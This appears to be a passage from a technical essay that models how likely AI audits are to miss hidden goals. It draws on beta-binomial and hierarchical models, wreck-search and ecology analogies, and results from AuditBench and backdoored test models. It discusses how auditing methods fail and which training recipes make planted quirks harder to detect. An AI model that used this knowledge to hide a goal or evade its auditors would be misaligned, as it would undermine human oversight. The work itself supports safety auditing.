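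The analysts still had doubts about the beacons, so they drew a second map that assumed neither had worked. In a 2011 conference paper, *Search Analysis for the Underwater Wreckage of Air France Flight 447*, they put the combined chance that the underwater searches would have found the wreck by then at 58%, or 29% if both beacons had failed. The next search began near the centre of the circle, in an area that the microphones had already covered. It found the wreck within about a week, on 3 April 2011, where the second map showed a high probability.

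The BEA's *Sea Search Operations* (2012) reconstructs how close the acoustic search came. A towed microphone passed about 2,350 metres from one of the beacons on 22 June 2009 and about 2,000 metres from it on 23 June. Each time it stayed within 2,500 metres for half an hour, close enough in theory for an operator to hear a signal. The other beacon had come off its recorder, and nobody found it. The recovered one did not give a normal signal even with a new battery. Stone and colleagues take this as a sign that the crash had damaged the beacons, but the BEA calls the test "not conclusive" because it was done more than two years after the accident. Nobody had recorded the raw sound from the towed microphones, so investigators could not check it later for a faint pulse.

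Failure of both beacons is still the best explanation. On the analysts' figures, if the wreck lay within range of one pass that detected nothing, the probability that neither beacon was working rises from 16% to 70%, and it rises to 96% after a second such pass. In the running example, misses are likewise evidence that the goal is undetectable.

Stone and colleagues later wrote that they should have computed a joint distribution for beacon failure and the wreck's location. The difference would have been largest where the microphones passed more than once. They describe multiplying a point's weight by 0.23, the chance of a miss, for each path that came within 1,730 metres. Under this rule, which treats the passes as independent, two passes would leave about 5% of the weight. But beacons that were dead on 22 June were still dead on 23 June, and a calculation that allows for this leaves about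 17%. The BEA's distances and depths imply that both passes came within 1,730 metres of the wreck, measured horizontally. If the analysts applied the rule as described, their main map cut the true location's weight to about a third of what it should have been.

*Optimal Search with Uncertain Sweep Width*, published in 1972, already provided the mathematics for a joint treatment. It covers searches with a sensor whose detection capability is fixed but unknown, and derives what a searcher should believe about both the target's location and that capability.

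In a comment on the 2014 paper, *Discussion* (2014), the statistician A. H. Welsh agrees that a Bayesian analysis suited the problem, but points out that it accounts only for the uncertainties the analysts include. Welsh argues that if they had believed the acoustic search had ruled out the area it covered, the wreck would not have been found, so the credit belongs to the people who used the method rather than to the method. Similarly, if auditors set u to zero, no number of misses will lead them to suspect an undetectable goal, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero.

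In *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014), Stone accepts that the method needs careful use but maintains that classical statistics has no framework for including such judgements. He repeats that one joint distribution would have been better than giving the BEA two maps, one for working beacons and one for failed ones. The joint distribution would also have given the probability that the beacons had failed. By the conference paper's figures, the underwater searches had a 71% chance of finding nothing if both beacons were dead and a 42% chance overall, so finding nothing should have raised the probability that both were dead from 16% to roughly 27%.

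## Goals that differ in how hard they are to find

The shared-state model sorts goals into two kinds and treats all the detectable ones as equally easy to find. In *AuditBench*, however, difficulty varied by degrees. A more realistic model gives each goal its own detection probability, θ, anywhere between 0 and 1. For a single goal, n looks all miss with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ, and M is the average of this quantity over the goals that the AI model might have:

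M = E[(1 − θ)ⁿ]

This average can be far larger than the value for a goal with average θ. Suppose that half of all possible goals have θ = 0.6 and half have θ = 0.1. The average detection probability is still 0.35, but sixteen looks all miss about 9% of the time, compared with 0.1% under independence. Nearly all of the 9% comes from the hard goals, which all sixteen looks miss 19% of the time.

### The beta-binomial model

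Statisticians usually describe such variation with a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to θᵅ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵝ⁻¹. A small α puts many goals near θ = 0, where they are hard to find, and a small β puts many near θ = 1. The beta function, B(α, β), is the integral of that expression from 0 to 1. Multiplying the density by (1 − θ)ⁿ only raises the second exponent by n, so the average is a ratio of two beta functions:

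M = B(α, β + n) / B(α, β)

The same quantity can be written as a product that needs only ordinary arithmetic:

M = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + n − 1)/(α + β + n − 1)

Each factor is the chance that a search misses, given that all the earlier ones missed. Every miss adds 1 to β, so the chance that the next search finds the goal falls from α/(α + β) at the start to α/(α + β + n) after n misses.

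The average detection probability is p = α/(α + β), and the variance of θ is p(1 − p)/(α + β + 1). The miss correlation is this variance divided by p(1 − p), so

ρ = 1 / (α + β + 1)

The average and the correlation therefore determine both parameters. In the running example, with p = 0.35, a correlation of 0.06 gives α = 5.5 and β = 10.2, and nearly all goals have detection probabilities between 0.1 and 0.6. A correlation of 0.5 gives α = 0.35 and β = 0.65, so most goals are either very easy or very hard to find, and about 16% have a detection probability below 1%. The success rates in *AuditBench* suggest that variation this strong is possible in practice.

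### Why M falls like a power of n

If looks are independent, each extra look multiplies M by the same factor, so M falls exponentially. In the beta model, the probability that every look misses a given goal also falls exponentially, but M, the average over goals, falls more slowly. The first looks find the easy goals, so M soon depends almost entirely on the hard ones.

After n looks, the goals most likely to have escaped are those with θ below about 1/n. Near zero, the beta density is proportional to θᵅ⁻¹, so the share of goals below 1/n is proportional to n⁻ᵅ. The full calculation gives, for large n,

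M ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × n⁻ᵅ

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. With α = 0.35, halving M takes about seven times as many looks. With α = 5.5 the decline is much steeper, but going from 16 looks to 32 still lowers M only about twelvefold, compared with about a thousandfold under independence.

Researchers have found the same curve by giving language models many attempts at each benchmark problem. They report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, and one minus pass@k corresponds to M. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) derives the power law for beta-distributed success rates, and *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses the same ratio of beta functions. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that any distribution whose density behaves like a power of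 θ near zero, not only the beta distribution, leads to a power law.

The beta model also predicts well in this setting. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits it directly to counts of successes and attempts, and uses a better way of allocating attempts between problems. Together, these gave estimates of pass@k at least as good as those of earlier methods in every case tested. These results support the shape of the curve, but they don't provide a value of α for hidden goals.

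### Equal averages and equal correlations

The table compares four models of the running example after sixteen misses. All have an average detection probability of 0.35 and a prior of 20%.

| Model | M after 16 looks | Probability that the goal is present | Chance that the next look finds a goal that is present | Looks needed to bring the probability below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 0.0010 | 0.025% | 35% | 8 |
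| Beta, ρ = 0.06 | 0.010 | 0.26% | 17% | 10 |
| Shared state, ρ = 0.06 | 0.100 | 2.4% | 0.1% | No number is enough |
| Beta, ρ = 0.5 | 0.27 | 6.4% | 2% | About 3,800 |

The beta and shared-state models with ρ = 0.06 give the same M after two looks, 0.436, because the average and the correlation determine the probabilities of the outcomes of two looks. After four looks the values are still close (0.21 and 0.23), but after sixteen they differ tenfold. Under the beta model, another look of the same kind is still worth taking, but under the shared-state model the auditor should change the method.

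The beta model has no ceiling, since M eventually falls to zero, but M falls slowly when the variation is strong. With ρ = 0.5, sixteen misses lower the probability of a goal only from 20% to 6.4%, a smaller drop than in the shared-state model with ρ = 0.06. For an auditor limited to a few hundred looks, there would be almost no difference in practice between this slow decline and a true ceiling.

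Another common choice is the probit-normal model, or one-factor Gaussian copula. It gives each goal a difficulty score from a normal distribution, adds separate normal noise for each look, and counts a miss whenever the total passes a threshold. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) uses it to model the errors of language models that answer the same true-or-false questions. With the average and correlation of the running example, it gives an M of 0.010 after sixteen looks, almost the same as the beta model. The totals from two looks at the same goal must have a correlation of about 0.10 to produce a miss correlation of 0.06, so the two correlations are not interchangeable.

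Turkmen and colleagues also prove that combining ever more models cannot reduce the error rate to zero if their errors are correlated. With 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.25 between the scores, for example, the error rate never falls below 4.6%. This lower limit doesn't apply to M, because an audit needs only one confirmed finding, whereas a few right answers are not enough to correct the combined answer when most of the models are wrong, as they are on the hardest questions.

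### Models that fit equally well and disagree

If auditors could learn the distribution of θ from their own results, they could choose the model that fits best. Ecologists have tried to do this with surveys of wild animals, where every visit to a site can miss a species that is present, just as every search in an audit can miss a hidden goal. MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002) proposed the standard model in *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One*. Volunteers heard American toads at 10 of 29 wetlands in Maryland, or 34%. MacKenzie and colleagues estimated that toads were present at 49%, based on how often repeated visits to the same wetland gave different results.

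Their model allowed the detection probability to depend on measured conditions such as temperature, but left open how to handle unexplained differences between sites. Royle and Nichols (2003), in *Estimating Abundance from Repeated Presence–Absence Data or Point Counts*, point out one likely cause of such differences: an observer has more chances to notice an animal at a site with more of them. If an observer detects each animal with probability r, a site with N animals has a detection probability of 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ. In their simulations, ignoring this variation made occupancy estimates too low. Ignoring it in an audit would make the absence of a hidden goal look more likely than it is.

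Allowing for the variation creates a new problem, because the analyst has to choose a distribution. In *Site Occupancy Models with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities*, Royle (2006) fitted models with several distributions to the same bird survey. Observers visited each of 50 stops along a route 11 times within about a month and recorded tree swallows at 29 of them. The table shows four of the fitted models. Deviance measures misfit, so lower is better. The last two columns are calculated from the estimates and the 29 stops with detections.

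| How detectability varies between stops | Deviance | Estimated share of stops with swallows | Chance that 11 visits all miss swallows that are there | Chance that a stop with no detections has swallows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 43.7 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 2% |
| Two classes of stop | 8.8 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 20% |
| Logit-normal | 9.7 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 47% |
| Beta | 9.8 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 80% |

The logit-normal model is similar to the probit-normal. The data are clearly inconsistent with equal detectability, but the other three models in the table fit almost equally well. Yet after eleven visits without a swallow, these three models give probabilities of 20%, 47% and 80% that swallows are there. A fifth model, based on the number of birds at each stop, fitted less well and put the share of stops with swallows at 0.64.

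Fifty stops are a small sample, and the beta estimate of 0.92 has a standard error of 0.29. But a larger survey would not necessarily settle the question. In a theoretical example with five visits per site, Royle considered a species present at 75% of sites, with logit-normal detectability. Under the closest beta model, it would be present at 91% of sites, and under the closest two-class model, at 62%. With 200 sites, a test would reject either wrong model no more often than it would reject the true one. On his figures, an 80% chance of rejecting the beta model would require more than 300,000 sites.

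The difficulty is well known from capture-recapture studies, in which biologists estimate the size of an animal population from how often they recatch marked animals. Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that reasonable models can predict practically the same catches from populations of very different sizes. The population size is then not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind could not determine it without further assumptions.

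With T trapping occasions, the chance of catching an animal exactly once, twice or up to T times depends only on the first T moments of the distribution of θ, which are the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θᵀ. If a second distribution has moments that are all, say, 10% smaller, and the population is larger by a factor of 1/0.9, the expected numbers of animals caught once, twice and so on are exactly the same. The simplest way to shrink all the moments together is to add animals that no trap ever catches. In the same way, a survey of ordinary AI models cannot distinguish a model with an undetectable goal from a model with no goal.

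Assuming that nothing is completely undetectable does not solve the problem. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) shows this with an example in which there are six trapping occasions and every animal has at least a 5% chance of being caught on one of them. Two distributions of θ predict identical catches, but for every 100 animals caught, one implies 22 uncaught animals and the other implies 15. In a second example, with five occasions and many animals that are hard to catch, a beta and a logit-normal distribution predict almost identical catches but imply 156 and 83 uncaught animals.

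Other statisticians replied that the problem depends on how much the analyst assumes. *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models* (Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini, 2006) gives a general criterion for identifiability that commonly used families of distributions satisfy. Link accepts that an analyst who knows the distribution is a beta can estimate the population size, but he sees no good reason to assume a beta rather than a logit-normal.

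Analysts can also avoid assuming a family of distributions for the detection probabilities. *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Farcomeni and Tardella, 2012) shows that the estimated share of undetected animals then converges to the sharpest lower bound the data can support. Auditors can use a lower bound on the share of goals missed to show that an audit is weak, but they need an upper bound to show that it is strong.

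### Known positives

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by testing cases they already know to be positive, because they can then count how many are missed every time. In a bowel-cancer screening programme in Sydney, by contrast, the number of missed cancers is unknown. From 1984 onwards, about 50,000 people tested themselves for traces of blood in their stool on six successive days. Doctors examined most of those with at least one positive test and found 228 cancers, but nobody examined the 46,553 people whose six tests were all negative.

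*Estimating the false negative fraction for a multiple screening test* (Lloyd and Frommer, 2004) proposed a beta distribution for the chance that a single test detects a patient's cancer. *Regression‐based estimation of the false negative fraction when multiple negatives are unverified* (Lloyd and Frommer, 2004) extrapolated from the patterns of test results without choosing a distribution.

Later analyses of the data again disagree. Böhning (2016), in *Ratio plot and ratio regression with applications to social and medical sciences*, compares three estimates of the number of missed cancers. A method that assumes all cancers are equally easy to detect gives 7 (3% of all cancers in the group), a lower bound that allows detectability to vary gives 33 (13%), and Böhning's regression gives 71 (24%).

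Held and Ranyimbo (2004), in *A Bayesian Approach to Estimate and Validate the False Negative Fraction*, estimated the false negative fraction at 26% with a beta-binomial model and 23% with a logistic one. The two estimates are close, but the 95% interval is 12% to 65% for the beta-binomial model and 12% to 38% for the logistic model. In *Estimation of the false negative fraction of a diagnostic kit* (2006), they averaged over many models instead of selecting one, and found that the estimate then depended largely on their prior assumptions.

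The programme also repeated the six tests on 122 patients with confirmed cancer, and 22 of them (18%) tested negative every time. If these patients were typical of the confirmed cases, this rules out the estimate of seven missed cancers. When Böhning added the new results to his regression, his estimate of the total number of cancers, found and missed, fell only from 299 to 298.

But doctors had examined all 122 patients because each had already tested positive at least once. Their cancers were therefore probably easier to detect than the average patient's, and could not have included any that never bled. *Impact of systematic false-negative test results*, a simulation study of the same kind of screening, treats as unknown the share of missed cancers that repeated tests would keep missing, and varies it from 0 to 100%.

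Planted goals work better as known positives in this respect, because researchers choose them before anyone has searched. For the population of goals they represent, researchers can count M directly without assuming anything about the distribution of θ, but only up to the number of looks each goal received. An example adapted from Link shows how little one can infer from the results about further looks. Suppose that in one population of goals, one in 15 is undetectable and the rest have values of θ spread evenly between 0 and 1. Link constructs a smooth distribution, with no undetectable goals, that has the same first nine moments. Nine looks at each of a million planted goals could not distinguish the two populations, since in both cases all nine looks would miss about 16% of the goals. After 1,000 looks, M would be 6.8% in the first population and 0.7% in the second.

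The sixteen runs per model in *AuditBench* therefore provide some evidence about an audit with sixteen similar searches. Extrapolating to a hundred searches requires an assumption about the hardest goals, and even a good fit to the existing runs cannot confirm that assumption.

### A different test, and measured causes of difficulty

A different kind of test can find cases that the first test always misses. If doctors had fully examined 2,000 randomly chosen people from the group with six negative tests, they could expect to find about three cancers if the group had 71 hidden cases, but probably none if it had only seven. Similarly, an auditor could take models that one family of methods has cleared and search them with another family. Goals that both families always miss would still go undetected.

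Measured causes of difficulty, called covariates, can also help by reducing the unexplained variation. When Royle halved the spread of detectability in his theoretical example, the beta estimate moved from 0.91 to 0.77 and the two-class estimate from 0.62 to 0.72, both close to the true value of 0.75. It was still practically impossible to tell which model was right, but choosing the wrong one mattered much less. Raising the average detection probability narrowed the gap between the estimates further. Royle concludes that ecologists should deal with low or variable detectability when they design a survey, rather than try to correct for it afterwards with a more complex model.

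For planted goals, auditors already know some useful covariates, such as the training recipe in *AuditBench*. In a real audit, they cannot record how rarely a goal affects the model's behaviour, or how well the model has learned to hide it, before finding the goal. MacKenzie and colleagues, by contrast, could record the temperature at a pond whether or not anyone heard a toad. Auditors can record the model's size, how its developer trained it and how readily it answers questions about itself, but these are useful only if tests on planted goals show that they predict misses.

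## Hierarchical models across runs, methods and families

The shared-state and beta models each describe looks from a single method family, but most audits use several. A hierarchical model combines the families by assigning the causes of a miss to different levels, from whether the AI model has a hidden goal down to chance in a single run. The cause at each level affects some looks together and does not affect others.

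Ecologists built a model like this for surveys that use several detection devices at once. Nichols, Bailey and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-scale occupancy estimation and modelling using multiple detection methods*, apply it to striped skunks in eight American national parks. Each sampling station had a camera, two hair traps and two track plates. If no skunk came near a station for a few days, all its devices missed together, however good they were. The model therefore has three levels: whether skunks use the area, whether one is near the station in a given period, and whether each device then detects it. In winter and spring the devices recorded skunks in 6 of 47 areas, or 13%, and the estimated share of areas in use was about 16%.

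A model for audits needs states that persist through every search, because an undetectable goal stays undetectable. In ecology, by contrast, a skunk that is elsewhere this week may return next week, so an ecologist who keeps surveying will eventually record it.

### Five levels, from the goal to the run

| Level | Probability | Looks affected together | Data that inform it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI model has a hidden goal | π | All | Hardly any, so π is mostly a judgement |
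| A common cause makes the goal undetectable by every family | v | All | Planted goals that every family misses |
| Otherwise, the goal is undetectable by family k | uₖ | All looks with family k | Planted goals that family k misses and another family finds |
| Otherwise, a run of a given method finds the goal | θ | All runs of that method | Repeated runs on the same planted goals |
| The run finds the goal or misses it | None: chance | Only that run | The audit itself |

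A shared cause of the misses could be an investigator that never thinks of the right explanation, or a goal so dormant that it leaves no trace even in the activations.

Let Rₖ be the probability that all the looks with family k miss a goal that this family can detect. The all-miss probability is then

M = v + (1 − v) × Π[uₖ + (1 − uₖ)Rₖ]

where Π multiplies the brackets for all the families. Each bracket is the shared-state formula for one family. If the family has one method with a constant detection probability d, then Rₖ is (1 − d)ⁿ. If detectability varies between goals, Rₖ can come from the beta model. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses beta-binomial models and mixtures of beta distributions in this way for repeated runs of an AI system on a small number of test questions. In an audit, planted goals take the place of the questions.

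If two methods in a family tend to miss the same goals, multiplying their average miss rates understates the chance that both miss. Suppose again that both methods have a detection probability of 0.6 for one half of all goals and 0.1 for the other half. If each method is run once, both miss 48.5% of the time, whereas multiplying the average miss rates gives 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42%.

A hierarchical model also lets auditors use what they know about some method families to estimate others, which statisticians call partial pooling. Suppose a new family has found five out of five planted goals. With a uniform prior, the estimate of its undetectable share is 1/7, or 14%. If earlier families had shares averaging 10%, and their spread suggests that this average should count as much as ten tested goals, the estimate falls to 1/15, or 7%. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends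 such models for AI evaluations, where repeated answers belong to questions and questions belong to subject areas, and where researchers often have fewer than 20 results per evaluation. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that ignoring this nesting biases estimates. But an auditor with only two or three method families has very little evidence about how much families differ, so the amount of pooling depends largely on the prior.

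### The limit with several families

As the looks with each family accumulate, every Rₖ shrinks towards zero, and

M → v + (1 − v) × Πuₖ

Suppose that v is 0.02 and that each family has a uₖ of 0.1. With two families, M tends to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 0.03, and the probability that the goal is present tends to about 0.7%. With one family, that probability tends to 2.9%, slightly above the 2.4% limit in the earlier single-family shared-state example, because the model here includes v as well as uₖ.

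| Families, unlimited looks with each | M | Probability that the goal is present | The same if v were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.118 | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.74% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.52% | 0.025% |
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.50% | 0.0025% |
| Unlimited | 0.020 | 0.50% | 0% |

Adding a second family makes a large difference, and adding a fourth makes almost none. The common cause accounts for two thirds of M with two families and 95% with three. After that, auditors gain more by reducing v, for example with a different investigator or a much wider set of prompts, than by giving the same investigator another tool to use on the same prompts.

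Splitting the same number of looks between two families gives most of the benefit of adding a second family. If the average detection probability is 0.35, as in the running example, sixteen misses with one family leave a 2.9% probability that the goal is present. Eight misses with each of two families leave 0.82%, and four with each of four families leave 0.55%.

Multiplying the uₖ assumes that, apart from the common cause, families share blind spots only by chance. Two families that read the same activations, for instance, probably share more blind spots than chance would predict, so auditors should treat them as one family or measure how often they fail on the same goals.

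### Estimating undetectable shares from planted goals

By the earlier calculation, a family that finds all of 14 planted goals could still have an undetectable share of up to about 19%. A Bayesian calculation also gives a mean. If u is the family's total undetectable share, from common causes and causes of its own, the probability of finding all 14 is (1 − u)¹⁴. If every value of u is equally plausible before the test, the updated distribution for u is proportional to (1 − u)¹⁴. Its mean is 1/16, or about 6%, and there is a 95% probability that u is below about 18%.

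With more goals, the upper limit falls roughly in line with the *rule of three*. If an event has not happened in n trials, 3/n is an approximate 95% upper limit for its probability. Lowering the limit for u to 1% therefore takes about 300 distinct goals, all of them found.

More runs on the same 14 goals do not lower the upper limit. Once a run has found a goal, auditors know that the family can detect it, and further runs only refine the estimate of how easily. The limit would still be 18% after a hundred times the current 224 runs (16 per goal). Extra runs do help with goals that the family has not yet found, because those may be difficult rather than undetectable. If each run has a 5% chance of detecting a goal, the first 16 runs all miss it 44% of the time.

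Computing power is therefore not the main obstacle. Sixteen runs on each of 300 goals make 4,800 runs, and Sheshadri and colleagues did more than twice as many for *AuditBench*. Many planted goals already exist too. For *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 682 models with known behaviours to train an add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. For *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) used 4,760 small models, each of which acts as a fan of a topic such as Star Wars when a prompt begins with a trigger phrase.

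However, these goals are not very distinct. All 4,760 fans follow one template, so a method that can find one fan can probably find nearly all of them. Shenoy and colleagues' models fall into eight categories, such as backdoors and harmful role-play. If a family found all 682 and each counted as a separate test, the upper limit for u would be 0.4%. If the goals in a category were always all detectable or all undetectable, there would be only eight separate tests, and the limit would be 28%. A hierarchical model with a level for category can represent anything between these extremes, but eight categories provide little evidence about a ninth.

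In a real test, Shenoy and colleagues' add-on produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 *AuditBench* models and none for the other six. With a uniform prior and each model counted as a separate goal, the posterior mean of u for this tool is 7/58, or 12%. The models share 14 behaviours, so the uncertainty is greater than 56 independent tests would suggest.

### Why Bayes' rule takes the mean

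For the 14 goals, all of which were found, u has a mean of 6% and an upper limit of 18%. Bayes' rule takes a single value of M, so an auditor who is unsure of u has to average M over the plausible values of u. For one family, M is a linear function of u, so its average depends only on the mean of u. With a mean of 6%, the probability that the goal is present after many misses is 1.5%.

Using the upper limit gives 4.3%. Given the prior of 20%, there is a 95% chance that u is low enough to justify a figure of 4.3% or less. A developer who has promised to stay under some threshold may prefer this more cautious claim, although 4.3% is not the probability that the goal is present.

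Using an upper limit as a "conservative" input can also make a risk look smaller. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of Smith's newborn daughter, who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no earlier positives. Because the disorder affects only about one baby in 250,000, the chance that she had it depended heavily on the test's false-alarm rate. That chance was 1.8% using the rule-of-three limit for the false-alarm rate, but 5.3% using the mean, which also drew on expert opinion.

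Assuming a high value of u helps an auditor avoid concluding too readily that a goal is absent, but it also makes further searches with the same family seem less useful than they are. An auditor who uses the upper limit everywhere may abandon a good method too soon.

### From planted goals to natural ones

All these estimates describe planted goals, but the auditor needs u and v for goals that might arise by accident in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant a goal by *narrow fine-tuning*, a short round of extra training on one behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports readable traces of this training in all 33 test models examined, even in their activations on unrelated text. According to the paper, these traces are artificially strong compared with those of realistic training.

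Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters. They used seven training recipes to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often when triggered. The quirks still differed greatly in how easy they were to find, and a recipe that made one quirk easy to find often made another hard to find.

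The most realistic recipe worked the quirk into the data for a stage of the model's original training, and it often produced the models that were hardest to read. When a quirk was planted by training a fresh model on the answers of one that already had it, activation oracles identified it 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% when the quirk was trained in directly. Diluting the quirk's training data with unrelated text, which *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* recommends, did not reliably make the quirk harder to find. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, dilution lowered the success rate in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

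Szablewski and colleagues used simple quirks and models with only about a billion parameters, but Shenoy and colleagues found a drop of similar size in a model with 70 billion. Their add-on is normally trained on variants of an ordinary model and then applied to a new variant. It described two *AuditBench* behaviours in 22% and 26% of its answers when the behaviours were new to the variant being examined. The rates fell to 8% and 10% when the behaviour was already in the model from which the researchers had made all the training variants. A natural goal that emerged early in training would also already be in that model.

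Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, the model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts when two inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". An AI agent had to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders had all helped auditors find planted quirks, but none improved the agent's predictions.

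Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted quirk is easy to notice because it shows up as a concept unrelated to the prompt, while the cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt itself. This is a serious reason to doubt that results on planted quirks transfer to natural behaviours, but it does not apply directly to hidden goals. A goal that a model carries from one conversation to the next might also show up as a concept unrelated to the prompt, and predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from finding a goal.

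The selection of test models is another reason for doubt. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* reports a score of seven out of seven, which leaves out the six models that failed its behaviour check. With a uniform prior, the estimate of u from that score is 1/9, or 11%. If the other six had real but rarely visible goals, and the method would have missed them all, the estimate would be 7/15, or 47%. Some of the six may have had no goal to find, but a filter like this also removes real goals that are rarely visible, and those are the most likely to raise u and v.

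There is also evidence that results transfer. Shenoy and colleagues' add-on was not trained on *AuditBench* models, yet the investigating agent succeeded more often with it (59%) than with any earlier tool. The add-on also exposed harmful training in 7 of 9 models that answer dangerous requests in coded text, although none of its training examples involved such text. On a replica of the model with 52 fictional reward-model habits, 16 of the habits were revealed with the add-on and 2 without it, but the add-on never identified the goal behind them. All of these behaviours were planted, so the results show transfer between ways of planting goals rather than to goals that arise naturally.

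However, a natural goal might be easier to find in one respect. Researchers trained the *AuditBench* models not to confess, and a model that acquired its goal by accident might not have had that training.

### Adding a discount for transfer

One way to include these doubts is to shift u when moving from planted to natural goals. On the log-odds scale, which keeps u between 0 and 1,

log-odds(u for natural goals) = log-odds(u for planted goals) + δ

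The average of δ is the discount, and its variance represents uncertainty about how large the discount should be. The families should share the same δ to the extent that they depend on the same artificial traces, in which case they would all perform worse than expected together.

Suppose that u is estimated at 0.1 from planted goals for each of two families, and that v is 0.02. Suppose also that there is an even chance that the estimates hold exactly for natural goals, and otherwise the odds of undetectability are six times higher for natural goals, so that u is 0.4 for both families. The average u is then 0.25, but the average of u × u is (0.01 + 0.16)/2 = 0.085, which is more than 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. M tends to 0.10, and the probability that the goal is present tends to 2.5%, compared with 0.7% if the estimates were certain to hold. If the discount were drawn independently for each family,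 with the same even chances, that probability would tend to 2.0%.

A discount can also apply to the detection probability of goals that remain detectable. Szablewski and colleagues and Shenoy and colleagues measured drops that left success rates at roughly 40% of their former level. If natural goals reduced each look's detection probability by that much and left u unchanged, eight misses with each of two families would leave a 3.0% probability that the goal is present, instead of 0.82%. Auditors could make up for this with more looks, since 18 misses with each family would bring the probability below 1%. But if u is 0.4 for both families, no number of looks can bring it below 4.2%. The measured drops are in average success rates, which don't distinguish goals becoming undetectable from goals becoming harder to detect on each look.

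Auditors can partly check a discount by leaving out one training recipe at a time, estimating u and θ from the others, and measuring how far the predictions for the omitted recipe miss. The typical error is a reasonable starting value for the extra variance. Szablewski and colleagues found that shuffling the training data changed their results much less than changing the recipe did, so such errors would partly reflect real differences between recipes. But this check treats natural goals as if they came from another recipe. If natural goals all differ from planted ones in the same way, comparing recipes will not reveal the difference, and auditors must still use judgement to set the average of δ.

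Estimates of u for a tool trained on planted goals should come from goals unlike those in its training. Boëlle and colleagues found that the standard version of such a tool soon memorised its training models, while its performance on *AuditBench* peaked early and then fell slightly.

### How much the priors decide

When the data contain no failures, estimates depend on the prior more than most statistical estimates do, even with a large amount of data. If the prior for u is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and a family has found all of m planted goals, the posterior mean of u is a/(a + b + m). This mean shrinks as m grows, but if two auditors' values of a differ by a factor of six, their estimates will still differ by about that factor. The table compares four priors for a single family, with v included in u.

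| Prior for u | Mean of u after 14 of 14 | 95% upper limit | Probability that the goal is present | The same after 300 of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (a = 1, b = 1) | 6.3% | 18% | 1.5% | 0.08% |
| Jeffreys, with most weight near 0 and 1 (a = 0.5, b = 0.5) | 3.3% | 13% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| Optimistic, mean 10% (a = 1, b = 9) | 4.2% | 12% | 1.0% | 0.08% |
| Sceptical, mean 30% (a = 3, b = 7) | 12.5% | 25% | 3.0% | 0.24% |

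Statisticians have proposed both the uniform and the Jeffreys prior as neutral starting points, but they give results that differ by almost a factor of two. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) shows that among the common neutral priors, only the uniform and one other agree with the rule of three.

Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should use real prior knowledge instead. Their example is a new X-ray contrast agent that has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the reaction rate, but a prior based on the old agent, which harmed about 15 patients in 10,000, lowers the limit to 0.11%. That prior is persuasive because the old agent had a long record. Nobody has a comparable record of how often auditors have missed natural hidden goals.

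Adding layers to the model can also make seemingly neutral priors pessimistic. Suppose that an auditor gives v and u₁ separate uniform priors. Before any data, the average probability that the first family cannot detect a goal is 75%, because the family can detect it only if neither kind of miss applies. After 14 of 14 successes, the average is still 12%, about twice the 6% from one uniform prior on the total. It is safer to choose a prior for the total share of goals that a family misses, and then one for the fraction of those that every other family would miss too.

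With several families, the fraction v matters most. With two families and each uₖ at 0.1, the probability that the goal is present tends to 0.25% if v is 0, to 0.74% if v is 0.02, and to 2.7% if v is 0.1. Halving both uₖ when v is 0.02 lowers it only from 0.74% to 0.56%.

Tests can lower the estimate of v, but slowly. With a uniform prior, reaching a posterior mean of 0.02 requires 48 distinct planted goals, each found by at least one family. Planted goals are also weak evidence about v in particular, because researchers have to think of a goal before they can plant it, and goals that nobody has thought of are among the most likely to escape every family.

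## Converting correlated looks into an effective number of independent ones

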